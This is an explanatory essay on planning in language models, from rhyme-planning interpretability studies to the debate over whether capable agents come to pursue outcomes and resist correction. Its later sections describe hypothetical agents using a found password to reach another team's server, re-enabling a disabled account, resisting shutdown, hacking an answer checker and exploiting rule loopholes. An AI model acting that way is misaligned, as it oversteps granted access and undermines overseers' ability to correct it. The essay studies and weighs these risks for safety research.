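Training on text rewards a model for predicting the next token, and doing that well can require looking further ahead. A researcher who studied Claude's internal computations gives an example in a comment on *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. Suppose someone asks what to call a person who studies the stars, and the answer is "An astronomer". To choose "An" over "A", the model has to predict that the following word starts with a vowel. A transformer can carry such a plan forward because it can use the intermediate results from earlier tokens when it computes each new one.

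*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for this kind of planning. In *forward planning*, the model represents a future word, which causes it to write that word later. In *backward planning*, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the planned word. For example, a model completing a sentence about the capital of Texas may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and this may cause it to write "Austin" two words later. But it would have written "is" before "Austin" anyway, so this would be only forward planning. Backward planning is closer to consequentialist cognition, because the model chooses its present word for the sake of a later one.

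Reading a future word from a network's activations doesn't show that the network is planning. A probe could also predict the next several numbers from a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, or the destination from a robot that always goes to the laboratory. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists three reasons why a probe might find a possible future in a network. The network may have computed the consequences of its options, it may only represent how things in its environment are related, or the probe may have learned to work out the answer itself. As with the Sokoban agent's plans, researchers have to edit the representation to find out whether the network uses it.

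### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise until the end of the line and only then look for a rhyme.

To trace the computation, the researchers built a copy of the network with more interpretable units, called *features*, most of which respond to a single recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. The "rabbit" features later helped produce the word "like", which set up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote instead that the hunger was "a powerful habit". They also inserted features for either "rabbit"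 or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time.

In these poems the model therefore planned both forward and backward. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some features, or the model may not always plan. They also didn't show that the model predicts how whole lines would turn out and compares them. The model seems to pick a promising last word and then write towards it, a little like the Sokoban agent drawing a route back from a target.

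### Planning and model size

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same abilities in five openly available Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The simplest test was to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right continuation is "an accountant". All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest always wrote "a", even where "an" was correct. The middle two did better, and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

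The smaller models often computed the answer but didn't adjust the words before it to fit. In a similar test about how many dogs were left, they could compute that the answer was one but still wrote "there are 1 dog". In the models that succeeded, features for the coming word activated other features that favoured the right article. Switching off the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. Boosting them to five times their usual strength made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often failed without the boost. These models seem to have the beginnings of the mechanism, but too few of the relevant features are active when they fail.

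Couplets require planning over a longer distance. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, but mostly without choosing the rhyme in advance. Near the end of the second line, features that signal the line is almost over made it attend to the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one sound with those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so they did plan forward. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but they made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did, so the models showed little sign of planning backward.

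There were a few exceptions over short distances. In some couplets, a feature for "night" became active just before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted features like this in the middle of ordinary stories, the larger models more often produced whole phrases that fit the word.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears late because it is hard to learn. A model needs a separate way of working backward for each kind of task, and small models may gain more by using their capacity for other things. Training on text may also weaken the incentive to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an" for its next prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, so it may gain more from planning.

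### Where a model keeps the rhyme

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over many first lines with one rhyme and subtracted the average for another rhyme. Adding the difference at the end of a first line usually changed the rhyme of the second line, and it also changed the words before the rhyme. After a line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

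To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took couplets the model had written, removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. If the model had prepared for its rhyme, the remaining words should make that rhyme more likely, even with nothing else to suggest a poem. In every model, the new word fit the original rhyme more often than chance. Steering models towards different answers to questions also changed whether they wrote "a" or "an" before the answer. Maar and colleagues concluded that even models with a billion parameters plan, though less than larger ones.

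Both studies included Qwen-3 models, so the disagreement comes largely from the tests. Maar and colleagues removed only the last word, so a model could pass by choosing its rhyme one or two words before the end. For example, a line that stops at "in" after someone has been hurt already suggests "in vain". Hanna and Ameisen found some planning over this distance too. But they may have underestimated longer planning. Their automatic search missed many rhyme features, so their edits may have changed only part of a plan.

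Where researchers make the edit also matters. In most models, Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme only by editing the last word of the first line. This is like changing the address on the delivery robot's parcel, which sends the robot somewhere else even though it may not have chosen a route yet. Editing the line break, as the Anthropic researchers did, is a better test because it leaves the original rhyming word in place.

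In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the line break with the rhyming word before it in 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break, especially in larger models. But when they replaced the activations there with those from a different couplet, the rhyme changed in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The best replacement worked 63% of the time, and they traced most of this effect to five attention heads that copy information from the rhyming word to the line break. The other models continued to rely on the rhyming word itself, even though the rhyme could also be read at the line break.

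Ma and Rui used only five pairs of couplets, so the 63% is imprecise, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is large. Maar and colleagues could also steer Gemma-3-27B at the line break, and they could do the same with Gemma2 9B, a much smaller model that Ma and Rui didn't test. So size alone doesn't determine whether a model stores its rhyme at the line break. Most of the open models can choose words that fit a rhyme, but there is little evidence that they choose the last word at the start of the line, as Claude 3.5 Haiku often seems to.

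### Learning to reason in writing

The depth limit described earlier restricts planning within a single pass, which is one reason for models to write out their steps. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, 2026) found that, in route-finding tasks, the models tested discovered strategies of at most three to seven steps without writing anything down.

Developers train models to reason in writing with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks with tests. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and each correct one earns a reward of 1. As in GRPO, described earlier, training then reinforces the solutions that score above the group's average. Suppose three of eight attempts are right, so the average reward is 0.375. In a simple version of the method, each right attempt is reinforced with a weight of 0.625 and each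 wrong one is discouraged with a weight of 0.375. If two of the right attempts found an error and revised their approach, but only one of the wrong ones did, revising gets a net weight of 2 × 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.875 and becomes more common. Trying another method or checking a result can become more common in the same way.

Written reasoning can work like a search, in which the model proposes a solution, tests it and goes back if it fails. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) provides evidence that models usually don't work out the whole argument before writing it. Their activations sometimes contained a rough idea of the answer early on, but no precise plan of the steps that would lead to it.

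Written reasoning isn't always planning, though. A model may write a paragraph about which action looks best now without predicting what would follow from it. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) proves that an agent that chooses each action by how good it looks at that moment can do arbitrarily badly over a long task, and that in some environments looking just one step ahead would give the best possible result.

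More thinking time also has diminishing returns. According to *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025), reasoning models used 5 to 20 times as much computation on simple tasks, mostly because they kept checking answers and exploring alternatives, without becoming more accurate. The extra time may be worthwhile on harder tasks, so an agent has to judge when to use it.

### How often an agent should plan

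Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, studied this choice in agents that act over hundreds of steps. They let an agent write a plan, follow it for several steps and then either keep it or replace it. By their rule, a new plan is worth making when

E[V(c, new plan)] − V(c, old plan) > C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise.

V is the reward the agent can expect from its current situation c if it follows a given plan. The costs on the right are the tokens it has to write, the time this takes, and the instability that comes from changing plans too often. In their model, the last cost is k · f · (1 − Q), where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. Frequent planning therefore causes the most instability when the plans are poor. The benefit of replanning usually grows as an old plan goes out of date, and it can jump after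 a surprise.

The rule resembles the earlier model of habits, in which a rat searches only if the expected improvement is worth the wait. But the language model doesn't calculate the expected improvement or the wait. Paglieri and colleagues hoped reinforcement learning would teach it to plan at roughly the right times.

They tested this in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. They first told a 70-billion-parameter Llama model how often to plan, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,024 of its games. One version learned to imitate both the plans and the actions, while another learned from the same actions with the plans removed. Finally, they trained the models by reinforcement learning in the game.

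| Agent | When it plans | Score (maximum 1) | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no extra training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, no extra training | Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, no extra training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, imitation | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
| 8B, imitation | When it chooses | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
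| 8B, reinforcement learning | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8B, imitation then reinforcement learning | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, imitation then reinforcement learning | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The large model did best when it planned every four steps. Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens and removed most of the gain. In a second task, the agent had to find a way through a graph that it could see only in part. The agent that planned at every step kept turning back to places it had just left, and an agent that never planned also turned back often.

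How often a model should plan depends on the model and the task. Without extra training, the 8-billion-parameter model played Crafter worse the more it planned. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the graph task with no plan or a single plan at the start, perhaps because the task was too easy to need more. Frequent planning also had a practical problem in Crafter, where Gemini sometimes confused the marker for a plan with similar markers from its training.

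The small model could learn when to plan, but only after imitating examples. With reinforcement learning alone, the planning version did worse than the version that never planned, which suggests that reinforcement learning mostly refines behaviors a model already has. After imitation followed by reinforcement learning, the small model slightly outscored the best version of the large one while writing 85% fewer tokens. Another language model judged that the small model completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and had a good reason to replace another 41%. The small model had become better at choosing when to plan, but many of its changes of plan still had no clear justification.

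Replanning can also help because the agent has since learned more about its surroundings. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that web agents did substantially better after exploring the site and making a second plan. The second plans were less like the ones people wrote, but the agents completed more of their steps.

### Whether written plans control actions

An agent might choose an action directly from its instructions and then write a plan that happens to fit. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the reasoning. The shortcut and the reasoning can both influence the same decision.

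Agents usually carry out the decision they state. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that higher reported rates of inconsistency came mostly from the software that extracted the decisions. An agent might write that it could call a bet but that raising is stronger, and the software would record the wrong move. But an agent that had chosen before it started to reason would also act on its stated decision. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports that some earlier studies found that models often settle on a decision early in their written reasoning and that the rest has little effect.

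Replacing the reasoning is a better test. In 396 cases, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with most of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different action. The agent's preferred action matched the substituted reasoning 68.9% of the time. The reasoning therefore strongly influenced the choice, but didn't determine it in nearly a third of cases.

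Replacing text may overstate the influence of individual steps, because the model can detect the changed text and reread it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, therefore changed the activations behind each step and left the text alone. Their models followed chains of two to six made-up facts, so they could work out how changing one step should change the final answer. In a model with 4 billion parameters, changing a step's activations produced the predicted answer 77% of the time, compared with 88% when they edited the text. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, changing activations produced the predicted answer 55% of the time overall, falling from 68% for chains of two facts to 30% for chains of six, where the written steps were most needed.

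In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) used a task in which an agent has to move unlocked files to an archive without touching locked ones. As it works, the agent occasionally gets a message that a file's lock has been switched, and it has to work out from the file's history whether the file is now locked. When the language model Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file were aimed at a locked one. When it reasoned before each action, the rate was 1.4% to 2.3%, even if the experimenters deleted its earlier reasoning after every turn.

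Earlier notes helped an agent that didn't reason afresh, but only while they were accurate. Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 situations in which a note correctly described a file as unlocked, then announced a switch that locked it. Without fresh reasoning, the agent moved the locked file in 10 cases if it had no notes and in 31 if it did. The agent kept using the note like a stored response after the file's status had changed. Fresh reasoning made the agent respond much more to the switches, but it still moved the locked file in 21 of the 75 cases, apparently because it confused the new switch with an earlier one. In a later run, numbering the announcements halved these mistakes.

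The content of the reasoning mattered as well as the extra computation. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots or an accurate table of the locks didn't give the same benefit. When the agent received reasoning written for a different history, it acted on that reasoning even where its own history contradicted it. This is good evidence that the text controlled the action. However, the agent mostly used the reasoning to work out the present state of the files. A planner needs to know this, but the experiment doesn't show that the agent compared future courses of action.

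The Crafter agents provide more direct evidence about plans. After reinforcement learning, the planning agent followed human-written plans more reliably than before. With these plans, it eventually collected a diamond, which it never did with its own.

### Turning plans back into stored responses

Reasoning at length before every action takes a lot of computation, so developers often train models to reach the same answers with less reasoning. In the simplest form of this *distillation*, a model reasons through many problems, and the developers train a model to give only the final answers. This is the language-model version of expert iteration, in which a network learns to choose the moves that a search has found. As with any stored response, the model may keep giving a distilled answer after the reasons for it no longer apply. If developers keep a shortened version of the reasoning, the model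 can still check the steps that remain.

In Crafter, the imitation agent that learned both plans and actions scored higher than the one that learned only actions. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the plans explained the actions and made them easier to predict, so the agent could learn more general habits.

Plans can also turn into stored responses when developers keep the written reasoning. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to write their reasoning before each action in simulated household tasks, science experiments and software tools. During training, the researchers regularly tested which action each agent would choose without reasoning first. These immediate choices improved about as fast as the choices made after reasoning. Reasoning still helped, but its advantage didn't grow, and the two choices increasingly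 agreed.

When Liu and colleagues inserted reasoning that supported a different action, later versions of the agents also kept more often to the action that the prompt alone suggested. The agents in the file-lock task readily followed inserted reasoning, but the right action there depended on a calculation that the model did poorly without written reasoning. In the household tasks, the prompt is long and often makes the next action fairly obvious, so training can teach the model to go straight from the prompt to the action.

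Paglieri and colleagues saw a similar change when they penalized their Crafter agents for each token of a plan. The agents planned less often and wrote shorter plans, but their scores hardly fell. The agents may have absorbed the planning into their policy, though some of the plans may have been unnecessary. Programming agents also seem to store whole routines. *From Plan to Action* (2026) found that they tend to follow a standard sequence of steps when fixing software, even when they aren't given a plan. For some models, that sequence includes reproducing the bug.

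The direct route from prompt to action may also make agents worse at new tasks. Liu and colleagues tested this by training agents to reproduce the reasoning in every example and the final action in only some of them. This weakened the direct route, and in most combinations of model and task, the agents then did better on kinds of tasks they hadn't seen in training.

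## From replanning around obstacles to pursuing outcomes

An agent that goes straight from the prompt to a stored response does well until it meets an obstacle its training never covered. The argument that capable agents must come to pursue outcomes starts from this limitation.

### The argument in seven steps

In 2023, when AI was still poor at long tasks such as large engineering projects, some people found it reassuring that language models didn't seem to want anything. Soares replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that this lack of wants was more or less the same fact as the inability to do long tasks. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the post, added that this fact disappoints technology investors as much as it reassures people worried about AI, and that developers are working to change it.

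Gillen and Barnett (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, made a similar argument about AI that could do new science on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Put together, the two versions run as follows:

1. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. Responses stored during training can't cover all of these obstacles.
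3. The agent therefore has to find new actions, and it has to choose them because they lead to the required outcome.
4. The outcome has to stay fixed while the plans change, or each obstacle would send the agent off towards something else.
5. So an agent that reliably completes such tasks behaves as if it wants an outcome.
6. That outcome may differ from the one its developers intended.
7. If people then try to correct the agent or shut it down, they are in its way, and it will try to get round them too.

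The first five steps are mainly about behaviour. Gillen and Barnett expect such an agent to be messy inside, and claim only that it will be approximately consequentialist. It may sometimes give up, and may obey rules unrelated to the outcome. The last two steps are meant to show that such an agent would be dangerous. Soares admits that he argues even less for the claim about unintended outcomes than for the rest.

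Suppose a company asks a software agent to release a new version of a program by Friday evening. On Friday morning, the server that compiles and tests the program goes down. The agent could wait for a repair, build the program on its own machine, ask an administrator for a spare server, or use a password it found in a log file to get into another team's server. Each option would change the plan but keep the goal of releasing by Friday evening. If the administrator then disables the agent's account, the agent will look for a way around that too, if the argument is right.

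### How much of a long task is new

Gillen and Barnett are concerned with tasks that people can describe only by their outcome. Nobody can write a recipe for curing cancer as they could for baking a cake, but they can describe success, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. Such tasks may also require inventing new methods, as when scientists on the Manhattan Project had to invent Monte Carlo methods to calculate difficult integrals.

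Gillen and Barnett argue that stored responses won't be enough. Preparing for every possible obstacle takes too many resources, as in Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, and training can't prepare an agent for a kind of obstacle that nobody thought of. Defenders of the argument add that a complete research plan would be too big to write down in advance. If a project has 20 experiments, each with five possible results that call for different next steps, the plan has 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible endings, and its author would have to interpret trillions of results that never happen.

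Counting branches exaggerates the problem, as Ginsberg's count of universal plans did, because one rule can cover many branches. "If a machine is down, find another that can do the same job" covers most outages. But the agent still has to work out which machine can do the job, and a surprising experimental result may require an idea that no existing rule contains. The case against relying on stored responses is therefore strong for work that keeps producing new kinds of problems.

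The argument is weaker for work that is merely long. One of Soares's examples is a long series of books with lots of foreshadowing. Critics answered that a writer can decide what will happen, note it down, and then plant the hints, with no surprises to overcome. Success at other long tasks can be defined without reference to the future of the world. A proof is correct or incorrect whatever happens after someone writes it down, and critics suggested that an AI could do much engineering in the same way, by finding a design that works in a simulation. Supporters reply that nobody knows how to define a cure for cancer without mentioning what happens to patients.

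Gillen and Barnett also reason by induction that if an agent has overcome a hundred obstacles on the way to a goal, it can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind. This is reasonable, but it leaves open which obstacles count as the same kind. For example, a broken server and an administrator's refusal can both delay a release, but an agent may have learned to repair or replace the server and to accept the refusal.

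### Strategies that serve an outcome without planning

An action can reliably lead to an outcome without being chosen for that reason. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay that questions two common predictions of disaster, illustrates this with examples from biology. A cactus grows spines, which deter animals from eating it, even in a greenhouse where there are no such animals. Natural selection built this strategy into the cactus, which grows spines without evaluating whether it needs them.

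A stored strategy can also serve an outcome that is several stages away. One parasite must get inside a grazing animal to complete its life cycle, and it makes infected ants climb to the top of a blade of grass every night, where such an animal may swallow them. Neither the ant nor the parasite has to foresee this. The ant's behaviour over a whole day doesn't serve a single end, since it gathers food to stay alive and then climbs to a place where an animal may eat it.

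The essay separates two properties that people tend to combine when discussing goals. A system is *internally coherent* in some setting if treating its parts as working towards one end helps predict what it does. It is *behaviourally flexible* if it can get round obstacles to whatever end it has at the time. The cactus is coherent but inflexible. A rat that has learned to walk three steps and press a lever has some of both. If an experimenter moves the lever three steps further away, the rat will probably walk six steps, whereas an animal with only a stored sequence of movements would stop after three and try to press the lever where it used to be.

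The software agent could be similarly flexible without forecasting anything. It might have learned to retry a failed build, then restart the server, switch to a backup, and finally ask the administrator. If each response worked often enough in training, this sequence would get most releases out on time. For the outages the sequence covers, the agent would want the release in the behaviourist sense, like the delivery robot with a complete table of moves.

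Soares's definition allows for this kind of wanting, but we can be less sure that such agents would resist correction. An agent with only that sequence has no response to a disabled account, so it has no reason to resist one. But if agents sometimes switched their accounts back on during training and got more reward as a result, training could store that habit too, just as natural selection stored the ant's climb. So an agent can resist correction without planning to, and being good at getting around obstacles doesn't mean it will resist correction.

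### One outcome per task or one outcome for everything

The software agent has to keep the release in mind while it changes its plans, but it may have no use for that goal on Monday. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* expresses the difference by changing the order of two phrases:

- For every task, there is some outcome that the agent pursues.
- There is some outcome that the agent pursues in every task.

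In the essay's example, a user asks an AI to make sure they get to a meeting next Thursday, and the AI sets reminders. In another conversation, it investigates a scientific question. The AI pursues an outcome in both conversations, and the meeting takes place well after the first one ends. But both goals came from the prompt, and the AI need not be pursuing any single outcome across the two conversations. The essay concedes that Gillen and Barnett may have shown the first statement to be true of capable AI, but it finds no good argument for the second in their report.

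It calls the stronger view *consequentialist planning*. On this view, training will by default give an AI preferences about the world that persist across tasks and extend beyond the current one, and the AI will choose its actions to satisfy them. Two well-known predictions depend on this. The first is that an AI will behave well during training only because this helps it pursue a different goal later. The second is that it will come to value reward itself and eventually take control of whatever supplies it. An AI whose goals came only from its prompts would have no separate goal to hide during training and no lasting reason to seize the source of its reward.

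People who expect AIs to have a lasting goal argue that an AI that behaves consistently must choose its actions by the same criterion in every situation. The essay accepts this, but suggests that the criterion could be "do what the user asks, within these standards", which stays the same across tasks without favouring any particular state of the world. A reader asked whether harmlessness is itself a lasting preference about outcomes. The author replied that it is a lasting value about how to act, and that it leads to different preferences about outcomes in different situations.

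One can always construct a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) to fit any behaviour after the fact, so finding one that fits an AI's behaviour doesn't help predict what the AI will do in a new situation. Predicting that requires knowing whether the AI actually calculates with a fixed function.

Another argument for lasting goals is that training may favour simple goals, and "get more of X" seems simpler than "get more of X during this task and then stop". The essay answers that many goals, such as baking bread, winning a chess match or arranging appointments that don't clash, have an end built in, so "get more of X" looks like the basic form only to someone who already assumes that goals are open-ended.

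These replies show that success at hard tasks doesn't require a lasting goal, but not that training will avoid producing one. Gillen and Barnett suggest that an AI trained on ambitious tasks may keep some ambitious motives, and a company that lets its AI learn continually on the job might favour systems that gradually acquire influence. The essay largely leaves the second possibility aside.

### Knowing what would work and wanting it

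Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, made a different objection to Soares's argument. A system may be very good at answering the question "Which action would produce the most X?" without wanting X. If the same system answers equally well when asked about Y, and shows no preference for X, it is applying its skill at predicting consequences to whatever it is asked about. Language models could already suggest ways around obstacles when asked, and Christiano pointed out that this wasn't the kind of wanting people had been worried about.

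Soares's defenders replied that a system that wants what its prompt tells it to want still wants something. They said the claim was only that skill at long tasks goes with wanting, and that whether the wants would be hidden or beyond anyone's control was a separate question for later. Some of them agreed that things would look much better if people could read an AI's goals in its reasoning and change them with a new prompt.

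The reply preserves the conclusion that a capable agent behaves as if it wants an outcome, but weakens it. If wanting the release includes wanting it only because someone asked, the agent may stop wanting it when that person says to stop. The claims about unintended outcomes and resistance to correction then no longer follow from wanting alone, so each needs its own argument. Christiano thought Soares's argument seemed persuasive mostly because it switched between the two meanings of "wanting".

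Part of the disagreement was about what to count as the agent. A calculator is still a tool when someone builds it into a machine that tries to make as much money as possible, but the whole machine is not a tool in the same sense. A language model may only answer questions, while a program around it prompts it for the next step, carries out the answer and repeats this until the release is out. The program and the model together pursue the release. A large company can also work towards a goal for decades through employees who mainly want to satisfy their manager this week.

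Defenders thought this moved the danger without removing it. Because the world is unpredictable, users can't follow a single complete plan and must keep consulting the system as things change, so the combination of system and user becomes the agent that needs to be safe. Critics answered that asking many times isn't obviously more dangerous than asking once. They also suggested a way to train for long tasks without rewarding the final result. On a six-month project, for example, a reviewer would rate how well each hour of work seemed to serve the project. The AI's only goal might then be to do work that the reviewer would approve of in that hour. It may be less effective than an AI trained on final results, though the critics didn't claim to know by how much.

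The critics' reassurance applied best to agents whose persistence came from human-written prompts and programs. They accepted that it would be weaker if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning. Developers now rely on reinforcement learning to train models to reason and act, so the critics' argument is less reassuring than it was in 2023.

Christiano also expected more capable systems to want things, but for another reason. He thought a system that gets high reward in a wide range of contexts is likely to want reward, or something that consistently accompanied reward in training. On this account, the danger grows with the system's competence and the variety of its training, and the length of its tasks isn't especially important.

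One commenter tried to turn the disagreement into a prediction. They gave a 70% chance that by December 1, 2025 an AI could write novels that readers in a blind comparison would prefer at least half the time to a random novel from a typical American bookstore. They were 85% confident that, if this happened, an AI about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it, without general goals that held across situations. They expected most of the persistence to come from a surrounding program that prompted the model to plan, criticise its work and try again.

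Another reader replied that the whole dispute was about what "tool-like" meant and how to measure it, and offered to settle this by asking a group of AI researchers to rate how much the system seemed to want things. Without an agreed measure, neither side would have learned much from a good novel. Novels were also a fairly easy case for the sceptics, since a writer meets few obstacles that call for a new strategy.

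### Planning in some contexts or with familiar tactics

*Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue between two writers, discusses agents that fall between those that only repeat what they have stored and those that pursue a goal by every means they know. Their main example is an AI that can carry out a six-month research project in machine learning and runs short of computing power. It could find graphics processors on someone else's server and try to get access by searching for passwords or tricking an employee. Both writers think the AI has to plan in order to do the research, but they disagree about whether it would plan to get into the server in these ways.

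One of the writers, Matt, thinks it might not. The AI could learn human researchers' tactics and then learn to combine them in new ways. It might know how to break into a server but never consider doing so, because a system may not use everything it knows when it plans. It might also plan only in some contexts. For example, it could look ahead in chess but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard, without regard to their effect.

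Like the critics of the compression argument, Matt doubts that more capable agents search more. Such agents may instead store better judgements and habits, which combine into behaviour that looks more and more like planning.

Matt's co-author argues that research would gradually remove these limits. Researchers constantly notice that they lack something, work out where to get it, and use it to plan further. An AI that had learned this pattern from thousands of different problems would also apply it when it lacked computing power. The co-author claims that any really original six-month project would have more than ten parts that are less like the AI's training than getting those processors is. If the AI can manage those parts, it would be odd for its planning to fail at the more familiar task of getting the processors.

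Matt had no immediate answer, but both writers saw that the comparison depends on what counts as "different" for a neural network. Matt's example is a model that can name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, can't name her son. To a person, these are two forms of the same fact. An agent that stores knowledge this way may find what it needs for one plan but miss it for another that looks just as simple. The co-author replied that general habits, such as thinking of places where the missing information might be, don't depend on what kind of information it is.

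They also considered whether developers could deliberately use training to limit an AI's planning. Suppose developers reward an AI both for solving problems and for reasoning in the style of a particular scientist. Matt expects this to change the range of strategies the AI considers without giving it a new goal. The co-author thinks the AI could learn the style as a goal, a habit, a belief or hundreds of small biases, and that training on behaviour wouldn't determine which.

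The difference might show only after months of work. An AI whose style is just a habit may notice that it rarely comes up with certain ideas and practise until it does, whereas an AI that values the style may keep it even if the research suffers somewhat. A habit of leaving other people's servers alone could also disappear once the AI noticed that the habit was slowing it down.

Agents that plan within one domain exist. The Sokoban agent, for example, plans only its pushes and can't examine its own methods and change them. The harder case is an agent that must do this to succeed, and the dialogue ended before the writers had fully discussed it. Matt's co-author doubted that any AI could be much more useful than people without sometimes failing and rethinking its strategy. A reader suggested that developers might let an AI rethink its methods but prevent it from reconsidering its broader aims.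 The co-author thought such a barrier was possible in principle, but doubted that ordinary training would produce one that held through six months of work on a very hard problem.

### How an agent could end up with the wrong outcome

Training rewards behaviour, and the same behaviour can come from different aims. Soares compares this with human evolution. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and friends who admired them, and in those days these wants led to descendants. Aliens watching them might have wrongly concluded that they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. An AI could similarly finish training with a mix of wants that had all correlated with success.

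Gillen and Barnett add that false beliefs can make an AI's goals look better than they are. Suppose a puzzle-solving AI could cheat by hacking the program that checks its answers. Its overseers give it low reward whenever it cheats, hoping it will learn not to, but training might instead leave it with a false belief, such as that the hack doesn't work. The AI would behave just as well until it found out the truth. Similarly, a software agent may leave the other team's server alone only because it believes the password has expired. Agents that do new science have to keep correcting their beliefs, so their good behaviour may not last if it depends on a mistake.

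Gillen and Barnett conclude that the goals developers intend are a small subset of those that training could produce, and that training is very unlikely to pick out the right one. One objection is that counting possible goals assumes the AI will have a goal of the relevant kind. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* repeats a parody of such arguments, in which a network that draws pictures on request could secretly draw a llama in its early layers and erase it before finishing. There are many possible llamas and only one way to draw none, but nobody expects secret llamas, because the network has no reason to draw one.

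The objection works against the claim that an AI will have a secret goal that lasts from task to task. It is less effective against the concern that an agent will make ordinary mistakes about what a task requires. An agent that takes its goal from the prompt can still pursue the wrong outcome if it has learned that "release the program" means "make the release page show a new version".

### When correction counts as an obstacle

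Shutting an agent down usually lowers the chance that it will achieve its outcome, but the agent won't necessarily resist. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* explains why by separating two claims. The weak claim is that avoiding interference would help the agent get what it wants. The strong claim is that avoiding interference is best given everything the agent values. Someone who wants money has a reason to rob a poorly guarded bank, but most people who want money don't, because they care about other things too. The usual arguments for self-preservation show that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to protect itself, which establishes only the weak claim.

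Byrnes's review describes three ways the danger might not arise. First, an agent can want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity and be helpful, as many people do. If the second desire is strong enough, the agent will follow it when the two conflict. Second, the agent's desire to finish the task may be of a kind that doesn't lead it to resist people. The critics' proposal to reward each hour of work for how good it looks to a reviewer aims to produce such a desire. Byrnes thinks this kind of idea is sound in principle but doubts it would be practical. Third, people could decide not to build AI that carries out long tasks on its own, and keep a person involved in the decisions.

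Byrnes offers these as possibilities and acknowledges that each has problems. The third has to withstand strong economic pressure. Gillen and Barnett argue that a person who had to understand and direct everything the AI learned would slow it to roughly the speed of human research. If the person approved whatever the AI asked to learn, the AI would in effect be directing itself.

The first possibility depends on getting the other want right. Gillen and Barnett accept that an agent can pursue an outcome under constraints, but they warn that an agent searching for ways to reach the outcome is also searching for loopholes in those constraints. A rule against false statements still lets an agent mislead someone with carefully selected true ones. A better rule would forbid leaving the person with less accurate beliefs, but that rule is about an outcome, so it may be as hard to train as any other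 goal.

### Three agents and a broken build server

The build server shows how much depends on the kind of planner. Suppose the agent's options have these chances of getting the release out by Friday evening:

| Option | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Wait for the repair | 30% |
| Build on its own machine | 60% |
| Ask the administrator for a spare server | 70% |
| Use the password for the other team's server | 95% |

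A local planner has learned to plan with the tools it normally uses to build software. It compares waiting with building on its own machine, and chooses to build. It may understand what the password would do, but it doesn't consider taking it. This protection depends on how the planner was trained. If searching for passwords often helped during training, the planner may have learned that tactic too.

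A planner with constraints considers all four options, rejects the password because using it would break a rule, and asks the administrator. An unrestricted planner uses the password because it is the option most likely to work. All three agents replan around the same obstacle and, at least on that Friday, behave as if they want the release.

The constrained planner's safety depends on its rule. If the rule only forbids using another team's password, the agent could ask a second agent, which already has access, to run the build. A rule against using any machine without its owner's permission would close that loophole.

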